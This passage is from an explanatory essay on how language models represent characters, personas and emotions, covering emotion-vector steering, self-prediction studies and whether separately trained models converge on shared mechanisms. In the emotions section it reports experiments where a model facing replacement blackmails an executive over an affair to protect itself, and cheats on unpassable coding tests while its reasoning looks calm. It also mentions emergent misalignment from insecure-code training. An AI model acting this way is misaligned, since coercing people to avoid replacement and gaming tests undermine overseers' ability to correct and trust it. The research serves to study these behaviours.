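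The same limit applies to the continual adjustments. Gradient descent removes changes that raise the loss on the training text, so it would work against a general impairment. It would not remove a state that left the predictions equally good, and it could strengthen one that improved them.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that good reasoning about an uncertain event, such as whether a character is angry, usually tracks several possibilities instead of running one detailed simulation. A reader who gives 60 percent to "Alice is angry" and 40 percent to "Alice is tired" is in neither state, just as a belief about a hidden Markov model is not one of its hidden states. But the text may soon make it clear that Alice is angry, leaving only one possibility to work out. A network could also start training with no resemblance to humans, learn an anger-like process from text, and reuse it as a template for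 every angry character.

### Three ways to predict a drunk

The argument is easier to judge after separating three things that might happen inside a model as it predicts Alice:

| Possibility | What the model does | Effect on predicting other people |
|---|---|---|
| Representing drunkenness | Records that Alice is drunk and applies what it knows about drunks | None |
| Running a drunk-like process for Alice | Reasons as badly as Alice does, but only to predict her words | None, if the process stays separate |
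| Being impaired throughout | Reasons badly about everything | Worse predictions |

The actress argument rules out only general impairment. Suppose Alice and sober Carol are exchanging messages, and Alice writes that 7 × 8 is 54. A generally impaired model would tend to make such mistakes when predicting Carol's messages too, which would raise its loss. The other two possibilities can lead to the same predictions as each other, both for Alice and for Carol.

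Telling these two apart would require looking inside the model. A model that only represents Alice's drunkenness might calculate 56 and then move some probability to nearby wrong answers. A model that runs a drunk-like process would contain the faulty steps that lead to 54, and changing one of those steps would change the predicted answer.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the actress might develop parts of her brain that are good at acting drunk. They also say they do not rule out a machine ever having anything like a human mental state. Their conclusion is about what to expect by default, and they ask anyone who thinks the actress comes to resemble her role for a further argument. But they go beyond the thought experiment when they say that a model trained only on kind words would be giving a performance and that its kindness "wouldn't be real". The premises are also consistent with a process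 that runs for one character and guides everything that character does.

### Simulators, roles and personas

A competing view gives the characters a larger role. In 2022, the pseudonymous writer Janus described language models as simulators. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) summarises this as the view that a model can run any character latent in its training data but has no particular identity of its own. Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed the idea in 2023 in terms of role-play. On their account, a dialogue agent maintains a distribution over the characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new line makes some of them more likely.

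Yudkowsky's post ends by denying that GPTs are simulators. He compares them to someone who predicts how a flint handaxe will chip, which doesn't involve behaving like flint. The comparison shows that prediction and simulation are different. It is less helpful for deciding how models predict people, because human writers often spell out their reasoning, and a model that learns to carry out the same steps can reach the same conclusions.

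*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, applies the simulator idea to AI assistants. In this account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The researchers distinguish the Assistant from the network as one would distinguish a character from an author. They consider it reasonable to talk about the Assistant's beliefs and goals, even if attributing them to the network is misleading.

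The account treats training examples as evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose a model initially gives 99 percent to the Assistant being well-meaning and 1 percent to its being malicious. A well-meaning programmer slips a security flaw into code 2 percent of the time, and a malicious one does so 60 percent of the time. After one example of flawed code, Bayes' rule gives

P(malicious | flawed code) = (0.01 × 0.6) / (0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.23

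After a second example, the probability is 0.90. Such updating would explain why models that learned to write insecure code, in an experiment by Betley and colleagues, also began to express a wish to harm humans. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters would write it, so the example is not evidence of malice. Models trained on examples with such requests did not become broadly misaligned.

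Some odd behaviour also fits this account. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, it continued by naming the goal as making paperclips, a standard goal for dangerous AI in stories. Post-training seems unlikely to have rewarded either statement, but the pretraining text includes both humans in blazers and AIs obsessed with paperclips.

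Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything stands behind the Assistant, and describe a range of views:

| View | What stands behind the Assistant |
|---|---|
| Operating system | A simulation engine with no goals of its own |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses between personas and may serve a goal that none of them has |
| Actor | Another human-like persona that plays the Assistant, faithfully or not |
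| Author or narrative | A story that may take the Assistant somewhere it did not intend to go |
| Shoggoth | An alien agent that plays the Assistant for its own purposes and could drop the mask |

The router is the least familiar of these. In one example, developers train a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. If the model can simulate both Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, it could learn to answer as Alice and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system as a whole would be deceptive even though neither persona lied.

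Yudkowsky and Soares's actress is closest to the shoggoth, since they describe whatever lies behind the mask as unknown and not very human-like. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the words as part of a computer file and completed the file. This counts against the shoggoth view, because a pretrained model might do the same, but an agent with its own goals would have little reason to.

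The other observation is harder to reconcile with a pure simulation engine. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability problem and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with the result that led to the harmless task 88 percent of the time and the other result 1 percent of the time. Across many versions of this test, the pretrained model gave the two results roughly equal probabilities. The preference could belong to the network itself, or the Assistant's traits could have affected how the model predicts other writers. Marks and colleagues don't think these observations are conclusive.

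### Traits and emotions inside the network

If models predict people by representing their characters, researchers should be able to find those representations and change them. Marks and colleagues review three such studies from 2025. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in versions of GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents, and strengthening or weakening it made the misaligned behaviour more or less common. Chen and colleagues found directions for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and found that both prompts and training data could shift a model along them.

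Lu and colleagues identified an "Assistant Axis" with the Assistant at one end, near helpful, professional human characters. Pushing a model towards the other end seems to make it stop identifying itself as an AI assistant. The pretrained versions of the models already contained this axis, as the persona selection model predicts. But Marks and colleagues warn that representations inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence towards inherited ones.

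The most detailed study concerns emotions. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, about characters who felt that emotion. The stories could not contain the word itself. The researchers recorded the network's activity from the fiftieth token of each story onwards and calculated a vector for each emotion e:

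vₑ = (average activity in stories about e) − (average activity across all emotions)

They then removed directions that also varied strongly in emotionally neutral text. The resulting vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one prompt, a user reported feeling great after taking a painkiller and asked for more. Raising the stated dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams increased the "terrified" activity in later layers, though the user sounded just as cheerful.

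To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the network's activity or subtracted them, which is known as steering. One test used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company. The model, in the role of an AI assistant, learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It used the affair for blackmail at these rates:

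| Change to the network's activity | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
| Less "desperate" or more "calm" | 0% |

Each change was 5 percent of the typical length of the activity vector. In another experiment, the model had to write programs that could not pass their tests without cheating. Cheating rose from about 5 percent when "desperate" activity was strongly suppressed to about 70 percent when it was strongly increased. One task was to add up long lists of numbers faster than was possible. The model's program checked whether the first few numbers were evenly spaced and, if they were, used a shortcut formula for the whole list. The model's reasoning stayed calm in tone even when increased "desperate" activity had made it more likely to cheat, so a reader could not have detected the change from the text.

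Strengthening an emotion did not always strengthen its effect. Adding a little "angry" activity increased blackmail, but adding a lot reduced it, because the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. This resembles the point about the drunken actress, since a strong state imposed on all of the network's computation can interfere with planning.

Similar representations exist in other models. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports that steering changed how three models classified the emotion in a text, in English and other languages. The classification usually changed to the intended emotion in more than 80 percent of cases. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) tested nine models with up to 3 billion weights, including versions with no post-training, and all of them responded in the expected direction. The study measured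 the response partly through internal emotion activity, which is weaker evidence than a change in what a model does.

Most of this machinery seems to come from pretraining. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that probes detect emotion equally well in base models, which have had only pretraining, and in models trained to follow instructions. Post-training changes how strongly the emotions are active. In Sonnet 4.5, it increased the activation of "brooding" and "reflective" and reduced that of "playful" and "enthusiastic" at the point where the Assistant begins to reply.

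### Whose emotion, and for how long

Sofroniew and colleagues also found that their emotion vectors mostly follow whoever is speaking. The "calm" vector was almost inactive during an excited user's message full of exclamation marks, but became active as the Assistant began its measured reply. Activity at the token just before the reply correlated at 0.87 with activity during it, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the user's message. The network had already computed an emotional tone for the reply that was partly independent of the user's.

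In dialogues, the researchers found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly perpendicular set for the other speaker's emotion. Neither set was specific to the user or the Assistant. The directions for the user's emotion during the user's turn were nearly the same as those for the Assistant's emotion during the Assistant's turn, and they stayed much the same when the speakers were "Person 1" and "Person 2". The researchers found no separate representation of the Assistant's own emotions, although they may have missed one.

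The vectors track the emotion relevant to the words being processed or about to come, rather than a lasting mood. In a story with a calm friend and an anxious one, the "calm" vector becomes active again in the later layers when "her" refers to the calm friend. Attention can retrieve that emotion from the earlier mention of her.

The researchers tried to find a persistent emotional state by training a linear probe on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. The probe identified the hidden emotion among 15 options 76 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent by chance. But when they applied it to ordinary documents, it responded to passages with no obvious emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the artificial dialogues. A lasting state could still exist in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or in the stored keys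 and values that attention uses.

These results bear on the three possibilities for the actress. The activity switches with the speaker, so it is not a general state of the network, and for emotions, too, the evidence is against the model being in the writer's state throughout. The activity is also more than a passive record, because increasing "desperate" changes the character's plans as well as its wording. It could be a variable that the rest of the network uses, or part of a process that resembles desperation in more detail. The steering experiments show that the representation affects behaviour, but not how closely the steps between the two resemble those in a person.

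### Function and feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and that depend on internal representations of that emotion. They say this does not imply any subjective experience. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a model which imitates an angry person won't be "actually angry". The experiments provide some evidence that the character, while the model is writing it, is angry in the sense of having an internal state that influences choices as anger does. They don't test whether it feels angry, because a system could respond to steering in this way whether or not it had feelings.

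Several differences from human emotion make it harder to judge whether the model feels anything. The model has no heartbeat or hormones, which some theories consider essential to emotion. A person has emotions from a single point of view, whereas the model uses the same vectors to represent the emotions of the user, the Assistant and any character in a story. Human moods also tend to persist, so someone who has had terrible news remains sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that persistence may be the wrong standard for a transformer, which can look up earlier activity when relevant. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a comment from a neuroscience group at Stanford, calls it debatable whether these computations can teach us anything about those in brains.

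### When the writer is an earlier model

Some of the text that models now learn from was produced by earlier language models. A model may be able to use itself as a template for this text, because the writer was also a transformer and learned from much the same text. Suppose an earlier model got a digit wrong in a long addition because the amount to be carried was very close to a whole number, the weakness that Wen and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B. A new model that adds in the same way might make the same mistake, and would then predict the wrong digit without any information about the earlier model. Training could favour recognising such text, since the new model could then use its own calculation without correcting it for a human writer's habits.

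This kind of self-prediction has limits. A model's pretraining data includes output from its predecessors but never its own, so it can at best learn about a related model. Most of that output also comes from assistants whose habits result from post-training, which the new model has not yet had. Predicting what it would write next wouldn't help by itself either, because for a model that only predicts, this is the same task as predicting what comes next in the text. Any benefit would have to come from reusing the intermediate steps.

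No experiment has tested this directly, but several have tested whether models predict themselves better than they predict others. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) compared 21 models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. It measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability, using log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), and separately asked the model which sentence was better. If models have access to their own probabilities, model A's answers should match A's probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model B, but they did not. The match was closer when the two models were more similar, with no further improvement when A and B were the same model. This is what we would expect if resemblance helps with prediction and a model has no special access to itself.

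Other results are mixed. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour predicted it better than other models trained on the same facts. The paper suggests that they briefly simulate themselves, which would explain why they failed on longer responses. They had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer after being asked "Are you sure?" *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the advantage in such studies to a model's access to its own learned concepts rather than to awareness of its own processing.

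Two other studies also gave contrasting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer was more useful for predicting its behaviour than an explanation from a model of another family that gave the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how often they would behave in certain ways. When the models were given records of their past behaviour, their predictions correlated at 0.19 with what they did, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated at 0.28. A model may have useful information about how it reached one answer without having a good picture of its general tendencies.

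Recognizing its own text is a separate ability, and whether a model shows it depends on the test. When *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models which of them had written a text, they were right about 10 percent of the time, no better than guessing. G. and Lindsey instead measured the entropy of a model's next-token predictions, which is low when the model is confident. Each of five large assistants was more confident when continuing its own answers than when continuing another model's answers to the same questions. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion.

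The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference. In OLMo 3, whose developers released versions from several stages of training, the difference first appeared during post-training. This is evidence that ordinary pretraining doesn't teach models to recognise their own writing, though pretrained models could still recognise the writing of language models in general.

Part of the effect comes from an internal signal for how surprising the last token was. A model's own text is less surprising to it, and steering towards low surprise made the next prediction more confident. G. and Lindsey also found that post-trained models tend to choose a topic before they start answering. Llama stored information about the intended topic at the token positions of the user's question. After Llama had freely chosen a food to write about, the researchers replaced the activity at those positions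 with activity from a request to describe haggis. Llama then reported that someone else had written the beginning of its answer.

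## Whether separately trained models arrive at the same mechanism

A model could use itself as a template for an earlier model's text only if the two compute in similar ways. Systems with the same outputs can work differently, as the XOR circuits and the clock and pizza networks show. Researchers studying how much trained models actually differ have reported both striking differences and close agreement.

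### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates, x and y, and its distance from the centre, √(x² + y²), and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the whole picture.

One of the networks comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. The site displayed 15 images, each generated by a network. A user chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm altered their networks to make the next 15. Networks started small and grew over the generations. The site set no target, so users chose whatever looked interesting. For comparison, the researchers arranged the evolved network into ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones and trained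 it by gradient descent to reproduce the same pixels, which gave a picture that looks identical to the original.

The only input is a position, so one can also display each neuron as a picture by colouring each pixel according to how active the neuron is there. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The network has only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network's neurons form an irregular patchwork with far more patterns, and the two halves of the skull match only in the output layer.

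In the evolved network, changing one weight alters the height of the mouth and changing another makes the skull wink, while the rest of the picture stays recognisable. Changing any weight in the trained network distorts the picture and almost always breaks its symmetry. The trained network calculates the two sides separately, whereas the evolved network can reuse one calculation for both. For example, a neuron that computes e^(−x²) has the same value at x and −x, so anything that later neurons build from it alone is symmetrical.

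Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured", because unconnected pieces handle a single regularity, and "entangled", because changing one piece disturbs others. They call the skull it draws an "imposter". The picture contains the network's output for every possible input, so the equivalent for a language model is everything it could ever write. A language model might therefore answer a vast range of questions well without using the general principles that its answers seem to reflect. Kumar and colleagues expect such a model to have more trouble learning or inventing something new.

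Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but gave the wrong total every time for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4 does not make this mistake, but they point out that it may have either a single procedure for adding or separate procedures that cover more cases.

They also cite the local rules that other researchers found in Othello-GPT and in models that do arithmetic. But neurons that seem to follow separate rules can be part of one procedure, as they are for addition in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers checked for this possibility in the skull network by examining its activity along other directions, but the activity still looked disorganised.

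Results from one image are hard to extend to language models. The trained network saw every pixel of its picture, so it never needed symmetry to predict a missing part. A language model encounters the same regularities in many texts and has to apply them to new ones. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on many skulls, but they don't know whether this would unify its representations of the two halves. Gradient descent may not be the main cause of the disorganised representations, since the evolutionary algorithm also produced more bloated networks when its target was a fixed picture. Gradient descent can also produce well-organised representations, such as the separate directions for independent processes that Shai and colleagues found in transformers.

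### Equal loss with unequal transfer

Such differences can affect what a model of text learns next. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models to fill in hidden words in artificial text. They generated the text from a random grammar, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. To test how useful the models' activity was for new tasks, they then trained linear probes on it to classify the grammatical symbols behind parts of each sentence.

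| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training that also aimed to harm later performance | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The "look-up table", a hypothetical model whose internal activity consists only of the correct probabilities, has the lowest loss but the worst results on both tasks. Ordinary models also kept improving on new tasks after their loss had stopped falling, and larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss.

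Liu and colleagues use a language of balanced brackets to illustrate how networks can make equally accurate predictions through different mechanisms. Each sentence has as many left brackets as right ones, and a model has to restore a hidden bracket. One network uses two neurons to calculate the difference between the numbers of visible left and right brackets. Another combines many neurons with random weights, adjusted so that the total is correct. Both restore the bracket perfectly. If the next task is to measure the difference in arbitrary strings, the first network already computes it, while the random neurons have no particular connection to it.

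These experiments used models with at most 730 million weights and much simpler text than a real training set. They show that a model's loss doesn't determine how well it will learn something else. But the researchers had to interfere with training to produce the worst trained model, so the result is weaker evidence about how much ordinary training runs differ.

### A shared core in different coordinates

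*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) compared ordinary training runs of three one-layer transformers that started from different random weights. The models learned to predict a process with four tokens, which at each step repeats the current token with probability 0.75 or moves to the next token in a cycle with probability 0.25. All three predicted almost as well as possible, but their weights were nearly unrelated.

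Schiffman then looked for an "algorithmic core" in each model, a small subspace of its activity that is enough to perform the task and that the model cannot do without:

1. Record the activity for N inputs as the rows of a matrix H, after subtracting the average. Collect in a matrix J how strongly each output would respond to a small change in each part of the activity. The decomposition HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ ranks patterns that both vary between inputs and affect the output. The core is the subspace spanned by HᵀUᵣ, where Uᵣ contains the top r patterns.
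2. Split each activity vector h into its part inside the core, Ph, and the remainder, h − Ph. The core is sufficient if the model still performs well with Ph alone. It is necessary if performance falls to about chance with only the remainder.
3. Write the activity inside the core as coordinates zₜ and fit a matrix A so that zₜ₊₁ ≈ Azₜ. The eigenvalues of A describe how the coordinates change over time, and they don't depend on which coordinates one chooses.

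Each core had three dimensions out of 64. With only the core, the models were still right 74.8 percent of the time. Without it, accuracy fell to between 24 and 26 percent, about the 25 percent expected by chance. The cores of different models lay at angles of about 75 to 90 degrees to one another. Yet when Schiffman matched the directions in one core with those in another, their activity on the same inputs had correlations of 0.999 for the first two pairs and 0.93 to 0.96 for the third.

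It is not very surprising that the cores are nearly perpendicular, because two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space are too, and one could rotate a model's whole residual stream without changing its behaviour. High correlations can also arise by chance. Schiffman found correlations of 0.89 and 0.65 for the two best-matched directions of random subspaces. The main evidence of similarity comes from the third direction, where the correlation was 0.95 for the cores of 12 trained models and 0.16 for random subspaces.

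Much of the models' agreement on what they represent also follows from the task. The next token depends only on the current one, so an accurate model has to distinguish four cases, and four points generally span three dimensions. The eigenvalues of A closely matched those of the process, but activity that only recorded the current token would produce the same eigenvalues.

Models can do modular addition in more ways, because 26 rotations with different frequencies are available and one is enough in principle. Schiffman trained three transformers to add numbers modulo 53. All of them learned to use rotations, as in the clock method, but with different sets of frequencies. With further training, the cores grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions and the number of rotations approached 26. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed the same, but Schiffman had to remove more and more dimensions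 to make the models fail.

The redundancy comes from weight decay, which penalises weights during training in proportion to their squares. Suppose a correct answer requires a total signal of 1. One rotation with strength 1 incurs a penalty of 1² = 1, whereas two equally useful rotations with strength 1/2 incur 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Spreading the signal evenly over all 26 would reduce the penalty to 1/26. When Schiffman switched off weight decay after the models had learned to generalise, the cores stayed small. Longer training with weight decay may therefore make models that begin with different rotations more alike, as each approaches the full set.

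Schiffman also studied six pretrained language models: three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. The models had to match a verb to its subject, and Schiffman measured how strongly each preferred "are" and "were" to "is" and "was". In every model, a single direction in the late layers was both sufficient and necessary for this task. In one test, reversing the activity along this direction after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 51 to 1 percent and raised that of "are" from 6 to 75 percent. In longer texts, the same intervention led a model to write that "all men is created equal".

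The positions of the same prompts along this direction correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 among the GPT-2 models and at 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. This is good evidence that all six models use the same variable for singular and plural. They may still identify the subject in different ways, since they may have already identified it before these late layers.

A task with more steps provides better evidence about computation. To complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model has to detect which name appears twice and output the other. Schiffman found one core at the repeated name and another at the last token. He then fitted a matrix that predicts the later core from the earlier one.

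Schiffman then matched the models' coordinates and transferred this matrix between them. When activity at the repeated name changed, the transferred matrix predicted an average of 60 percent of the change in the other model's later core, compared with 77 percent for that model's own matrix. The models therefore share part of the relation between two successive variables, though different attention heads may compute it.

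### Whether an explanation is unique

To compare the mechanisms of two models, researchers first need to know what each mechanism is, but a single network can have many valid interpretations. Méloux and colleagues found many circuits and two algorithms that fit one small XOR network. When they widened its hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of valid interpretations of its circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. In a larger network that learned to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

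Choosing the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues note that this may not matter if the aim is to predict or control a network. Physicists similarly use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different basic entities but make the same predictions. But the choice of explanation could change whether two models are judged to share a mechanism.

Explanations of narrow behaviours may be closer to unique. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, split a transformer's weight matrices into simple components, each of which reads one direction of activity and writes to another. Earlier researchers had split a whole four-layer model this way twice, from different random starting points, and the best-matching components had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5.

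Vigouroux and Sharkey looked only for the components that process two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Their repeat runs agreed much more closely. In a 12-layer model, they swapped the output directions of a few components, which made the model swap the two completions and had little effect on other text. Both lines are memorised phrases, so the result may not extend to behaviour that takes several steps.

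*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* presents a way to compare two models without explaining either. It treats two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The researchers make variants of each model by changing components that do not affect the task, then measure how well a linear map turns one network's activity into another's. The resulting score is 0 if each model is always closer, by this measure, to its own variants than to the other model, and 1 if it is equally likely to be closer to either.

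To check the test, the researchers built transformers by hand that detect whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four algorithms sorted the numbers, and two used counting to find duplicates. The test could distinguish the algorithms across 100 variants of each. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the test also detects partial similarity.

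The researchers then applied the test to GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The average score was 0.13 for models from different families, and 0.73 and 0.92 for models within the same family. Earlier researchers had also traced different circuits in the two families. Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights counted as equivalent, so an explanation of the small model might also apply to the large one.

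The test depends on knowing which components are irrelevant, and it could miss a shared algorithm if no linear map relates the two models' activity. Its result may be compatible with Schiffman's, which did not include Pythia. Two models could also have the same relation between their cores but produce it with different circuits.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed more broadly that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow and learn from more data, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's theory of ideal forms. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supports the hypothesis and reports that vision and language models share semantic distinctions that match human judgements.

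The original study took 1,024 pictures with captions and counted shared neighbours. For each picture, one lists the k other pictures that an image model represents most similarly, and the k captions that a language model represents as most similar to the picture's own caption. The score is

(number of picture–caption pairs in both lists) / k

averaged over all pictures. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement for one pair of models. With k = 10, the score was 0.135, so 1.35 of the ten neighbours matched on average, compared with 0.1 by chance.

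When they searched among 15 million pictures instead, the score fell to 0.008, while pairs made up of two language models or two image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, but in a large one, the image model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car. Agreement remained stable when the researchers let k, the number of neighbours compared, grow to 1 percent of the collection, so text and image models share broad categories.

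Koepke and colleagues also measured how similarly different models order the distances between items. Within a category, the orderings from six language models had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Over all items, the agreement between a text model and an image model was only 51 to 58 percent of the agreement between two image models. Longer captions reduced this gap, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

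Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that measures of overall similarity tend to give wider networks higher scores, even if the networks are unrelated. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs, while two 80-layer models have 6,400.

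Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between pictures and captions to find how much agreement to expect by chance. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that comparing ten neighbours among about a thousand pictures still measures only agreement on broad categories.

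Researchers also disagree about whether better models will close the gap. Koepke and colleagues found that, among recent language models, those with higher reasoning scores no longer match image models more closely. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative, though language and image models still match much less closely than models of the same kind do. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues report that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations. They attribute this to the data and do not expect scale alone to fix it.

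Koepke and colleagues found that language models' representations are much more similar to one another than to those of image models. But language models learn from overlapping collections of text, so this similarity may partly reflect shared data rather than convergence on one best representation. Models with similar representations can also use different algorithms. Clock and pizza networks both place numbers on circles but add them differently, and models that represent an Othello board similarly may update it by different rules.

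### Comparisons with the brain

Researchers have made similar comparisons between language models and people, and some treat the results as evidence that the models process language as humans do. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the usual method, which 22 of 25 recent studies used. People hear or read a text in a brain scanner, and a model processes the same text. Researchers then fit a linear map that predicts the brain activity from the model's activity. The correlation between predicted and measured activity is called the "brain score".

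A high score may only mean that both systems respond to the same features of the text. If rare words change the activity of both a brain region and a model, the activity of one will help predict the activity of the other, even if the two process the sentence differently.

In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested several explanations for this alignment with recordings of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in Mandarin, English or French. Activity from BERT models predicted activity in a broad and similar set of brain regions in all three languages. The pattern hardly changed from layer to layer. If the model's layers corresponded to successive stages in the brain, different layers should have predicted different regions best.

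The models' activity also did not consistently predict brain activity better than FastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. This suggests that much of the brain score comes from the meanings of individual words. Yang and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect information that models and brains both represent, and that they provide little evidence that the two perform the same steps.

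Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set stricter conditions for a claim of alignment:

- The model's activity must predict the brain better than controls do, such as random numbers or the same activity shifted in time.
- It must reproduce the patterns of similarity found between brain recordings.
- Removing a proposed mechanism from the model's activity must specifically harm predictions of the matching brain signals.
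- The match must come close to the agreement between brain recordings.

None of the 146 final comparisons met any of these conditions. The method could detect a signal that was present, since an artificial signal passed all four tests and repeated brain recordings passed the test of similarity patterns in one data set. But few independent recordings were available for comparisons with models, and Jia does not rule out that a language model could pass.

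*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) reports that models specialised in different domains better match the corresponding brain systems. It compares six such models by how well each predicts activity inside a brain system relative to activity outside it. A general sensitivity to words would not explain this pattern, but differences in the information the models carry could, even if the models don't use the same steps as the brain.

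### The level at which models agree

Separately trained language models are most alike in what they represent. They have similar variables for some simple properties, such as whether a subject is plural, and texts that are close together in one model's representations tend to be close together in another's. Their weights have almost nothing in common, though part of that difference is only a choice of coordinates. Circuits can be similar within a model family but differ between families.

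Separately trained models learn the same algorithm less consistently. The models that tracked shuffled objects sometimes learned different algorithms when only the order of their training examples changed, but six pretrained models shared much of one step in choosing between the names Mary and John. This fits the theorems about prediction, which constrain the distinctions a model preserves but not how it computes them.

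## What training favours, and whether the analogies describe it

Many mechanisms could produce the same predictions, but they aren't necessarily equally likely. A mechanism is likely to appear in a trained model only if gradient descent tends to reach it from random weights. For the models that tracked shuffled objects, the researchers considered four algorithms, but training only ever produced two of them.

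Many people reason about what training favours by comparing a language model to an actress, a monster behind a mask or a product of evolution. Each analogy depends on assumptions about how training works.

### What a network learns first

Before training, a network's weights are small random numbers, so it gives every token about the same probability. Raising the scores of common tokens lowers the loss in almost every context, and the network can do this without using the context. It therefore learns word frequencies early, then short patterns, and later more complex ones.

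A calculation with two weights shows why gradient descent learns strong patterns before weak ones. A network whose output is the product uv of two weights has to learn a pattern of strength s, with loss ½(s − uv)². Gradient descent changes u at the rate v(s − uv) and v at the rate u(s − uv). If both weights start at the same small value a, each initially grows as a·e^(st), where t is time. At that rate, growing a hundredfold takes (ln 100)/s units of time, which is 4.6 for a pattern of strength 1 and 18.4 for one of strength 0.25. The weaker pattern has almost no effect for a long time and then appears quickly. If both weights start at zero, they never change.

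Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, observed such stages in transformers with a single layer. In their artificial text, the next token depends on the previous 12, which form three groups of four:

P(next token) = softmax(A₁m₁ + A₂m₂ + A₃m₃)

Here mₖ is the average of the tokens in group k, the matrix Aₖ turns this average into scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The first group has the most influence and the third the least. A transformer can solve the task with one attention head per group.

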